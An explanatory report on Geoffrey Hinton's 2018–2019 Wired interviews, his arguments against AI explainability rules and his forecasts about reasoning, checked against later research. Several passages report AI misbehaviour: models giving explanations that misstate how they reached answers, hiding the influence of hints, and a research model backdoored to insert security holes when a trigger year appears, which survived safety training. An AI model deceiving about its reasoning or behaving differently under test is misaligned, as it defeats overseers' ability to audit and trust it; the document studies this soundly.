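# Geoffrey Hinton's Expectations for AI in Two Wired Interviews, 2018–2019

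## The two interviews and what each one records

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist best known for his work on neural networks, programs made of simple connected units that learn by changing the strengths of their connections. The magazine Wired published two interviews with him, in December 2018 and May 2019, while he worked at Google. The first was a question-and-answer piece from a government conference in Montreal, and the second was the edited text of an onstage talk at Google I/O, the company's developer conference in California. Both cover what neural networks could and couldn't yet do, and how much their designers should borrow from the brain. They were published before ChatGPT was released and before the spring of 2023, when Hinton said publicly that AI could surpass people much sooner than he had thought and might threaten humanity.

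### Hinton's position at the time

Hinton kept working on neural networks through long periods when most computer scientists thought little of them. An earlier interview, O'Reilly's *Geoff Hinton*, counts him among a small group of academics who kept the technology going while interest and funding were limited. He spent part of the 1980s on the computer science faculty at Carnegie Mellon University, as Spice noted in *Hinton Shares 2019 Turing Award for Deep Learning* (2019). Outside the field, he is known mostly for a 2012 image recognition result that beat the standard methods by a wide margin and helped turn the industry towards neural networks.

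By 2019 Hinton was a vice president and Engineering Fellow at Google, chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, and an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. ACM (2019), the professional body for computing, listed these posts on 27 March 2019 when it named him, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize. The announcement came between the two Wired interviews, which appeared in December 2018 and May 2019.

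### How a neural network learns

Hinton explained how the units in a neural network work on stage in May 2019, and VoiceTube, a site for learning English from videos, has the full transcript. Each unit is a very loose imitation of a nerve cell. Each incoming connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The unit multiplies the activity on each connection by its weight, adds up the results, and sends an output if the sum is big enough, or nothing if the sum is negative. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, … gives the output max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

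Hinton told the audience that a network connecting enormous numbers of artificial neurons will do anything. He said, "It's just a question of how you change the weights."

To change the weights, you need a score for how well the network is doing, which Hinton called the objective function. It might measure how often the network labels pictures correctly, or how well it fills a gap in a string of words. For each weight, you work out how a small change would affect the score, then move the weight in the direction that improves it.

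For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3 outputs 0.7. If the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.09. Raising the first weight by 0.01 reduces the error to about 0.078, while raising the second by the same amount reduces it only to about 0.084. So both weights should go up, the first about twice as far because its input is twice as large.

With only two weights, you can find how each one affects the error by nudging them one at a time, but with a billion you would need a billion trial runs for a single step. Backpropagation instead starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus to compute the slope of the error E with respect to every weight. Each weight w then changes by a small step, w ← w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this over many small batches of examples,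 starting from random weights, is called stochastic gradient descent, the method behind almost everything Hinton discussed.

Hinton co-authored a famous 1986 paper on backpropagation. Synced's *Google I/O 2019* (2019), a trade report on the talk, credits him with introducing the method, but "popularising" is fairer, since other researchers had already worked out versions of it.

Hinton and his colleagues expected backpropagation to solve everything, but it didn't. In the 1990s data sets were small and computers were slow, and rival techniques called support vector machines did a little better on small data. Networks with many layers mostly failed to train, though LeCun's convolutional networks, which could read handwriting, were an exception. Hinton admitted on stage that he had misread the problem for years. He had suspected the algorithms and the reliance on hand-labelled examples, but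 the problem was mainly scale.

In about 2005 Hinton found a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, without labels. The first layer learns features that account for the pixels, the next learns features that account for the first layer's features, and so on. He could prove that each extra layer improved a bound on the probability the network assigned to its data. His students then moved the work onto graphics chips. Their speech recogniser only slightly beat the best academic system on a small data set called TIMIT, but work first done in 2009 was running in Google's Android phones by 2012.

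The image result came the same year. Fei-Fei Li had built a large public set of labelled pictures with an accompanying competition, and a student told Hinton that they had to enter it. Another student, Alex Krizhevsky, who Hinton said "could make GPUs do anything", programmed LeCun's type of network to run on graphics chips.

Hinton acknowledged that nobody had predicted any of this from theory. Researchers in conventional AI thought that a system with a billion random starting values would get stuck, and that you'd have to build in a lot of knowledge by hand. He called it "basically an empirical discovery" that such a system works, and that it works better the bigger you make it.

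### The December 2018 interview

Wired published "Google's AI Guru Wants Computers to Think More Like Brains" on 12 December 2018. ArtsJournal's *Should AI Learn How To Think More Like Human Brains?* (2018), which linked to the piece two days later, gives that date. The interview took place at an AI conference that Canada hosted for the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* (Swofford and Champod, 2021) gives this setting and quotes the interview at length.

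The conference was a one-day event in Montreal on 6 December, with the theme "Enabling the Responsible Adoption of AI". Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's page, *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, puts attendance at about 150, while Swofford and Champod report over 200 experts. The theme probably shaped the interview. Wired's questions turned to AI's proper role in decisions about people, and Hinton, after saying he was no expert on social policy, argued against making AI systems explain their decisions.

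The other main subject was the brain. In the passage that ArtsJournal picked out, Hinton said that deep learning, meaning learning in networks with many layers, does well with relatively few connections and a great many examples. He thought the brain has the opposite problem of "extracting knowledge quickly using lots of connections". If he was right, a computer that learned like a brain would need far less data than the systems of 2018 but many more weights.

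Tom Simonite probably conducted the first interview, which labels its questioner only "WIRED". Swofford and Champod credit him in their reference list, and so do Sokol and Flach (2021) in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, a paper from a different field. The two lists disagree on the year (Sokol and Flach wrongly give 2019), so one probably wasn't copied from the other. Both are second-hand evidence, not Wired's own byline. Neither list suggests that the questioner was Nicholas Thompson, Wired's editor in chief, though readers could easily assume so because he conducted the second interview.

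### The I/O conversation

Thompson introduced himself by name and title at the start of the second interview, on 9 May 2019 in Mountain View. Synced reported that the room was packed and the chat lasted 40 minutes. It was one of more than a dozen talks that Google called Inspiration Sessions, whose speakers also included an astronaut, an animator and a rock singer, according to Google's *10 lessons learned from Inspiration Sessions at I/O 2019* (2019). So Hinton was talking to developers at his employer's event. Thompson was friendly and opened by praising Hinton's persistence, though he pushed back in places.

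Most of the talk covered history and science. Hinton was most worried about computer vision. He explained that if a few pixels in a picture of a panda were changed, a network could confidently classify it as an ostrich, while a person would still see the same panda. He partly blamed the fact that the vision systems of the day passed information only forwards, from pixels to answer, whereas the brain's visual areas also have connections running back. He thought a network should use such connections to check whether it could reconstruct the layer below from the layer above, and said his colleague Nick Frosst was finding that reconstruction made networks harder to fool.

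Thompson asked whether this was cheating, given that brain scientists hadn't agreed what the backward connections were for. Hinton replied that he was taking ideas from the brain because it works, and that his approach was "neuro inspired, not a neural model". This is the clearest statement in either interview of how he used the brain in his work. He also thought the success of gradient descent in machines made it more plausible that the brain does something similar, though nobody knew how it would get the gradient.

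Hinton's own research at the time was on "capsules", a design for vision in which the network determines where to send information and describes each object within a frame of reference. A person can see the same shape as a tilted square or an upright diamond, but a convolutional network has only one description for it. Thompson pointed out that building in frames of reference looked like the old mistake of wiring in rules by hand. "It is exactly that error," Hinton replied, and joked that having condemned it for so long, he was allowed to do a tiny bit of it. In two sentences of the May 2019 interview, he also mentioned that other people at Google had since invented transformers, which likewise determine where to route information, and called that "a big win". Later chatbots run on transformers.

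Hinton also spent several minutes on dreams. He had four theories about them and explained two before Thompson, with eight minutes left, moved on.

### What Wired cut

Wired ran its edited version the following week. Most of the cuts did no harm, but two removed passages that bear on how sure Hinton was of his predictions. In one, he recalled how far progress in machine translation had exceeded his expectations. That remark still reached the public through Synced and through VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain*, published on the day of the talk.

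The other is an exchange near the end. Thompson had heard a podcast in which Hinton said he valued the ideas of new graduate students most, because they weren't locked into old ways of seeing things. Thompson asked whether Hinton himself might be locked into anything that a new student might shake up.

"Yeah, everything I said."

The remark was quick, and Thompson treated it as a joke and changed the subject, so it should not be read as a considered retraction of the previous half hour. But it fits the rest of the transcript fairly well, since Hinton had just described misdiagnosing his field's main problem for years and had said he might never finish capsules. Google, Synced and VentureBeat also left out the exchange, so a reader who relied on print would have seen a more confident Hinton than the audience did.

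VentureBeat made Hinton sound even bolder by joining two separate remarks. It quotes him as saying of neural networks that "anything we can do they can do ... better than [they have] any right to". On stage, the first half was about what machines would eventually be able to do, and the second half came from a later answer about how surprisingly well gradient descent works. He did not say there that machines would outdo people. When Thompson asked whether neural networks would also be bad at the things human brains do badly, Hinton answered, "Quite possibly, yes."

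Both interviews omit two subjects that a reader in 2026 would expect. Hinton gave no date for general AI, meaning AI that can reason and act across the range of tasks a person can, though he had discussed timing with the writer Martin Ford in a book of interviews published in November 2018. He also didn't talk about machines taking control from people. The last question at I/O came closest, when Thompson reminded him that he had once compared AI to a backhoe, which can dig a hole or, if badly built, wipe you out. Hinton replied that he would never deliberately work on weapons, so the worry he expressed that afternoon was about what people might build the machine to do.

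### The claims that can be checked

Some of what Hinton said can't be tested by events, such as his view that "consciousness" is a pre-scientific term that will go the way of "vital force". A good deal of the rest can. From the December 2018 interview:

- Rules requiring AI systems to explain their decisions would be a disaster, and regulators should judge the systems on how they perform.
- The brain learns quickly from little data by using a great many connections, and computers would gain by working more like it.

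From the I/O conversation:

- Neural networks will eventually do anything that people can do. Hinton put his confidence at 99.9%, and kept back the remainder in case we are all living in a simulation.
- Abstract reasoning will be among the last abilities they acquire.
- They will win at motor control, where in 2019 they were only beginning to compete with the best other methods.
- Bigger networks work better, and as computers get faster it pays to do most of the learning without labels.
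- Vision systems need top-down reconstruction to become robust, and frames of reference should make them much better at handling new viewpoints.
- Assistants that really understand conversation will be able to teach children, though changes in education will take longer than a couple of years.

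## Should regulators require AI systems to explain themselves?

In the December 2018 interview, Hinton said his technical knowledge was relevant to one policy question, whether regulators should insist that people be able to explain how an AI system works. He thought such a requirement would be "a complete disaster".

Hinton first argued that people can't fully explain their own decisions. Someone choosing whom to hire relies partly on things they can measure and partly on gut feeling, and has no idea how the gut feeling works. If you demand an explanation, Hinton said, you force them to make up a story. He thought neural networks had a similar problem, because what a network has learned sits in about a billion weights that no short rule sums up. For example, he said, if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved that problem long ago.

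Hinton argued that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform, as employers judge people. Regulators should run experiments to see whether a system is biased, or whether it is likely to kill fewer people than a person would.

### The 600,000 weak regularities

Hinton gave a more exact version on 31 May 2024, when Nicholas Thompson interviewed him again. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Thompson asked why it is so hard to look inside these systems and understand what they are doing. Hinton answered with what he called an extreme case, in which a big data set is used to answer a yes-or-no question. In the data, 600,000 weak regularities point to yes and 300,000 point to no, all equally strong. The answer is clearly yes, but the only way to explain it is to go through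 the 600,000.

Hinton didn't say how weak each regularity was, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Log-odds are a convenient scale for evidence: the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and each regularity counts for 0.00001. Then the total is

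(600,000 − 300,000) × 0.00001 = 3

and the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. If you take away any one regularity, the probability changes by less than one part in two million. You can't give the ten main reasons either, because no ten matter more than the rest.

Hinton also doubted that you could get far by studying single units. Units next to the input or output may make sense, but the effect of a unit deep inside the network depends on what the other units are doing, so it changes with every input. In the early days, he had tried adjusting a small network by hand, using a computer with a three-button mouse. One button made a weight smaller, another made it bigger and the third showed its value. He found it "really difficult" and said backpropagation was much better.

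The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion only follows if the regularities have nothing in common. Suppose a system is deciding whether to grant a loan, and 350,000 of the regularities favouring yes depend on the applicant's income. If the income were much lower, those regularities would disappear, the total would fall to −0.5, and the probability of yes would drop to 38%. "You got the loan because of your income" would then be a true and useful explanation, even though nobody had listed the individual regularities. Evidence probably groups like this more often in a loan application with twenty boxes than in a photograph with a million pixels. Hinton's example of recognising a pedestrian therefore supports his case better than most of the decisions people want explained would.

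### Do people know their own reasons?

Hinton's claim about people has experimental support, though less than it had when he made it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

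Most people answered without noticing the switch. Participants spotted it at once in only 46 of the 354 swapped trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later mentions are counted. Some of the reasons they gave could not have been real, because they referred to features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters who didn't know which trials were which found the explanations for swapped faces as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

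Participants may have noticed the swaps and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. But in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) found that people often kept quiet about swaps in a computer version with colour photographs and no card trick. Their 41 participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters then revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped, the share reported at either point rose to 92%. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including the ones they said nothing about.

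This weakens the claim that people are blind to their own choices more than it weakens Hinton's argument, which was about what happens when you demand a reason. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and eight of those ten said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture they hadn't chosen. Most of the ten had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, so people will make up reasons even when they know they didn't make the choice they are explaining.

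Still, choosing the prettier of two pictures is different from deciding on a mortgage, where a loan officer has written criteria and a file that somebody else can check the stated reason against. Similarly, an employer who claims to have rejected a candidate for lack of experience will find that hard to defend if the person hired had less. Hinton's argument leaves out that even an invented reason gives the other side something to test.

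### Do AI systems know theirs?

A chatbot will give a fluent reply when asked to explain its answers, unlike the image networks of 2018, which couldn't be asked why they had detected a pedestrian. But the reply may not describe what happened inside the model.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), for example, describes how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One process estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people but developed its own way of doing it. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have calculated its answer, but Anthropic's researchers found no sign of any calculation.

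In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often something like this happens. He gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. He then added hints pointing to a particular answer and picked out the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. The working acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the working but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are the part most users read.

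These rates are rough, since Young also found that three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also disagree about what the hint test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems possible, because a model nudged towards answer C might find a genuine argument for C and write it down. But this wouldn't reassure a regulator much. If the hint were an applicant's ethnicity, the regulator would want to know whether it had influenced the answer.

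A model could explain itself more reliably if it could observe its own internal states. In some experiments, researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it detects the change, and some models do so more often than chance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a control in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any alteration to its internal activity. The four models they tested still often reported tampering, probably because they detected something odd but couldn't tell what it was. Singh and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't yet show that language models monitor their own states.

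*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models trained to choose between options according to a hidden set of preferences. The experimenters compared the preferences a model described with those its choices revealed. The score for how well they matched rose to 0.83 during training, although nobody had trained the model to report on itself. This result is encouraging because it shows that self-reports can become fairly accurate, at least for simple preferences in a controlled setting.

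Hinton's comparison holds up well for now, because people and language models both produce convincing reasons that may have little to do with how they reached their answers. A rule that a company could satisfy by publishing its chatbot's explanations of its own output would be close to worthless.

### What an explanation is for

But regulators don't have to ask the model to explain itself. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues pointed out that courts usually ask people which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently, not which neurons fired. Regulators can answer the second question by changing the input and running the system again. The loan example works this way, and it would work just as well whether the model had ten weights or a billion.

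Hinton's proposal works less well for individual decisions. If tests show that a lender's system is right 95% of the time, that is a good reason to let the lender use it. But a rejected applicant can't learn from those tests whether the system was wrong about her, or which entry on the form to dispute.

Cynthia Rudin objected more radically in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that explanations added afterwards are often misleading and that important decisions call for a model people can follow from the start. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Three rules using only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

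Rudin and Hinton disagree less than it seems. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, like criminal records, where a simple model often does as well as a complicated one, and his is strongest for raw pictures and sound, where nobody has found rules that work. Researchers are also trying to make large networks easier to follow, but this tends to reduce accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes networks forced to reason through a fixed list of human concepts, which do worse when the list leaves out something relevant. Networks with far fewer active connections also lose accuracy, though making them bigger can restore it. A sensible regulator could require a simple model wherever one works equally well, which would cover a lot of lending and sentencing but not pedestrian detection.

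European law requires an explanation closer to Doshi-Velez's kind than to the kind Hinton feared. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies when a decision based on a "high-risk" system, in areas such as hiring and credit, seriously affects someone. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed, this right was to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems of this sort by up to 16 months.

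The EU's data protection law already gave people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a cheap phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Hinton was right that a full account of a billion weights would be impossible, but a company can comply with the law without giving one.

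### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research offers another way to get an explanation, by examining the network's internal activity. Hinton was largely right about single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have partly got round this by looking for patterns across many units, which they call features. In May 2024, Thompson asked Hinton about a version of Claude in which Anthropic had strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, so that even a love story took place there, and suggested doing the same for compassion. Hinton thought developers could make a model more empathetic by training it on examples of empathy rather than by adjusting its weights directly.

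Since then, researchers have explained some individual AI answers quite well. When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic found an internal step representing Texas. When the researchers replaced it with California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than any explanation it could write, because changing the supposed cause changed the result. It also shows that at least some decisions inside a large network have a short explanation, unlike the decision in Hinton's extreme case.

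Such successes are still narrow. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls its own explanations of a model's behaviour incomplete.

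Even a careful explanation of a small network can be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe the case of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract algebra. One team explained how the networks performed the task, a second argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete. If specialists need three attempts at a toy problem, a regulator shouldn't expect a developer to certify that a frontier model contains no hidden motives. At most, the developer can honestly report that it searched a certain part of the network and found none there.

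### Judging systems by results

Hinton's alternative also has problems, and one of them has got worse since 2018. In the 2024 interview he explained why he thought bias would be easier to measure in a machine. A system trained on old white men's decisions about whether young black women should get mortgages will probably be biased, but you can freeze its weights and examine it for as long as you like, whereas people behave differently once they realise you are examining them. Hinton called this "the Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. He thought the target should be a system considerably less biased than the one it replaces, since you will never remove bias completely.

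This is good advice for a system that scores mortgage applications, because you can submit the same application thousands of times and change only the applicant's sex. But some AI models now show the Volkswagen effect, and freezing the weights doesn't prevent it, because a frozen network can still react to signs that it is being tested. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

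In that case, a later team trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The classifier would have warned a regulator who otherwise had only test results, though it didn't explain why the model wrote bad code. This result is probably the best argument for requiring developers of the most capable models to give inspectors access to the internals as well as the outputs. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for.

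Self-driving cars were Hinton's main example of judging AI systems by their results. In 2018 he thought that people "kind of accept" a car that has far fewer accidents than human drivers, even if nobody quite knows how it does it. That was already optimistic, because in March that year an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona, and the state suspended the company's tests. By 2024 Hinton had changed his mind. He told Thompson that the public would not accept a self-driving car that killed half as many people as ordinary cars: "They have to kill almost nobody for you to get away with it." He regarded this as a political problem, and still thought it would be rational to accept the safer system.

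Driverless cars have had good results since then. Researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company's own staff did the study, but the difference is large.

Deaths are harder to measure because they are rare. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that dangerous, the chance of it driving N miles without a death would be e^(−N/100,000,000), which only falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. So a regulator who wants to be reasonably sure that a new car is no deadlier than a human driver has to let it drive hundreds of millions of miles first, mostly on public roads. After any big change to the software, it's also unclear how many of the old miles still count.

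Investigators also learned things from the Herzberg crash that they could not have learned from an accident rate. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been moving. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigators didn't have to trace every weight to find these faults, and their findings showed engineers what to fix.

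## How soon reasoning and general AI would come

At Google I/O in May 2019, Hinton said that neural networks would eventually do anything people can do, and that reasoning would be one of the last things they learned. He was almost certain of the first forecast but gave no date, so it is hard to disprove. The forecast about reasoning was riskier because it predicted the order in which networks would learn abilities, and by late 2026 that order looked mostly wrong.

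### What networks could do in principle

Thompson asked Hinton whether a neural network could in theory recreate everything a human mind does, once we truly understood how the brain works. Hinton said this sounded like something in a John Lennon song. Asked if he was 100% confident, he said he was a Bayesian, meaning someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, so he was 99.9% confident.

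Hinton argued that people are neural networks, so whatever people can do, some neural network can do. That is hard to dispute if you think the brain runs on ordinary physics. But it doesn't show that the networks Google was building could do the same, because their units are far simpler than nerve cells. It also doesn't show how soon a network could match people, since birds proved that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

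Hinton accepted that a completely different kind of machine might have succeeded. According to VoiceTube's transcript, he imagined researchers starting with logic, building "some really fancy theorem prover" and then getting it to see by reasoning about what was in front of it. He had no philosophical objection to this approach, but it hadn't worked.

He still held the general view in May 2024. When Thompson asked whether anything in the human mind was beyond these machines, he answered "No," according to Digital Watch's transcript. By then he also believed the machines would surpass people.

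### Why he expected reasoning to come late

Thompson suggested at I/O that networks had mastered the senses first. Hinton answered "Yes and no," because people are also very good at motor control, where networks were only just catching up. He expected abstract reasoning to take longer, saying that people learn it late and that it would be "among the last things these neural nets learn to do". Synced reported abstract reasoning as the last major hurdle to humanlike intelligence, a slightly stronger claim than Hinton's.

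He gave no other reason on stage, but he explained more of his thinking in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford's book of interviews. For decades, most AI researchers had pictured reasoning as applying rules that turn strings of symbols into new ones, as in formal logic. Hinton thought this was disastrously wrong. He believed the brain works through big vectors, long lists of numbers that record how active its units are, and that AI would too. He thought researchers should try to find out how the brain reasons with these vectors, but he expected that to come fairly late.

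He also dismissed the idea of using a neural network for perception and a traditional program for reasoning. He compared this to a carmaker admitting that electric motors are good and then using one to inject petrol into the engine.

The comparison with children is the weak part of the forecast. A child has to see and move long before she can do algebra, but a language model doesn't have to learn in that order. It starts with text, much of it written by adults explaining their reasoning, and never has to handle objects. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described the opposite pattern from child development. He wrote that it was easier to get a computer to do well on an adult's intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's perception and movement. Moravec was writing about hand-programmed computers, though. In 2019 Hinton could reasonably think that machine learning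 had changed this pattern, since neural networks had just had their biggest successes in speech and vision.

### The dates he gave

Hinton did give some dates outside the Wired interviews. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation after a meeting at the Royal Society in London, in which Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he didn't expect AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said. This was late even for the time, since the median answer in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050.

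Ford, who interviewed his subjects between February and August 2018, asked Hinton when AI would reason as well as a person. Hinton said it wouldn't for quite a long time, and that networks would be better than people at all sorts of other things first. Ford also asked when a whole system would be as intelligent as a person. Hinton didn't like this question because he didn't expect anyone to build single general-purpose machines like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*.

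Ford proposed a Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a person in conversation. The usual version lasts five minutes, but Ford wanted two hours of wide-ranging conversation. Hinton saw a reasonable probability that a machine would pass "somewhere between 10 and 100 years" from then, and a very small probability that one would pass before the end of the next decade.

Hinton's numbers are for conversation, though people sometimes treat them as his timeline for general AI. Counting from 2018, his range runs from 2028 to 2118. The end of the next decade presumably meant 2029, so the two statements overlap slightly, and he obviously wasn't aiming for precision. A 90-year range is also so wide that it is unlikely to prove wrong. Ford got two other guesses on the record for the year when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. The inventor Ray Kurzweil guessed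 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks guessed 2200. Hinton's range includes Kurzweil's year, even though Hinton thought anything that early very unlikely.

Between 2015 and 2018, the earliest date Hinton took seriously moved from 2070 to about 2028. Part of the difference may be because the questions differed. He also made the 2015 remark in passing, whereas Packt let the people in the book revise their answers before publication. In 2023 he brought his estimates forward again.

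### How the order turned out

Reasoning came much sooner than Hinton expected, at least in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

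In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to find out whether a list of conditions can all be met at once. Each condition names three statements, specifies true or false for each, and is met if at least one of them matches. With n statements in total, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, which is more than a million billion when n is 50. The hypothesis was that the time any method needs grows exponentially with n. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster method with no human input.

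Hinton told Ford it would be quite a long time before networks were really as good as people at reasoning. Eight years later, networks were solving problems in mathematics and logic that specialists had failed to solve, so the forecast was wrong for this kind of reasoning. Proofs are a favourable case, though, because a developer can check whether a proof is correct and train the model on the result. This is much harder for a business decision or a medical diagnosis.

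Models still make odd mistakes about what they see. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. But the best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, even though the researchers had built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong.

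Harder visual tasks produce a similar pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers 24 models and 522 tasks, and sorts 8,573 failed first attempts by cause. If every model tried every task once, about two thirds of first attempts failed. Errors in perception, such as misjudging an object's size or orientation, caused 53% of the failures, and errors in abstract reasoning caused only 5%. But another 41% came from errors in what the paper calls latent inference, which means working out things the picture doesn't show, such as how many objects are hidden behind an obstacle or what somebody intends. Many people would call that reasoning too. A model that misreads the picture may also never get far enough to make a reasoning mistake, so the 5% probably understates how often its reasoning would have failed.

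*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 short questions on tasks from reading text to tracking objects, also found consistent weaknesses in models' ability to see things that people see easily. Hinton was right that perception would come early, since networks recognised speech and photographs well before they could prove theorems. But he didn't expect reasoning to overtake perception while these gaps remained.

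His forecast for motor control is harder to judge, partly because it covers so many tasks. In October 2019, five months after the I/O conversation, OpenAI published *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A neural network controlled the fingers, but an ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The hand solved the hardest scrambles only about 20% of the time. AI did better at flying. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their drone had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions.

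Hinton later changed his ranking of which human abilities AI would surpass last. In May 2024 he told Thompson that, compared with people, AI was worst at physical manipulation, although it was improving quickly. He had advised Thompson's son to become a plumber, partly as a joke. In the New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024), he gives students the same advice. People think their intelligence makes them special, he said, but their bodies might be the last thing that's better. Five years earlier he had said reasoning would be last. His claim that neural networks will surpass people at motor control could still come true, because he set no deadline.

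### Conversation and the Turing test

The best evidence on conversation comes from much shorter tests than the one Ford proposed. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Guessing would be right half the time, so a machine passes if interrogators choose it about as often as they choose the person.

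Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, significantly more often than they chose the real people it was up against. The experimenters had told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With only a basic instruction to seem human, it was chosen in 36% of its games. Interrogators also chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, some because it was too rude or sarcastic to match their idea of an AI.

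The study analysed 1,023 games among 284 people, but the typical game had only eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that someone was human. A model therefore has to hide much of what it can do to pass, which is rather different from conversing as well as a person does.

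In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a 15-minute version, which addresses the objection that five minutes is too short. Conversations in this version had a median of 22 messages. They used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Interrogators mistook GPT-5 for the person in 59% of games and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, in 56%.

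Llama's scores in the two versions are roughly comparable, because the researchers gave it the same persona and recruited from the same online service both times. Llama scored 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the longer ones, while ELIZA's score fell from 27% to 17%. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, but with around 150 Llama games in each version, Llama's drop could easily be due to chance.

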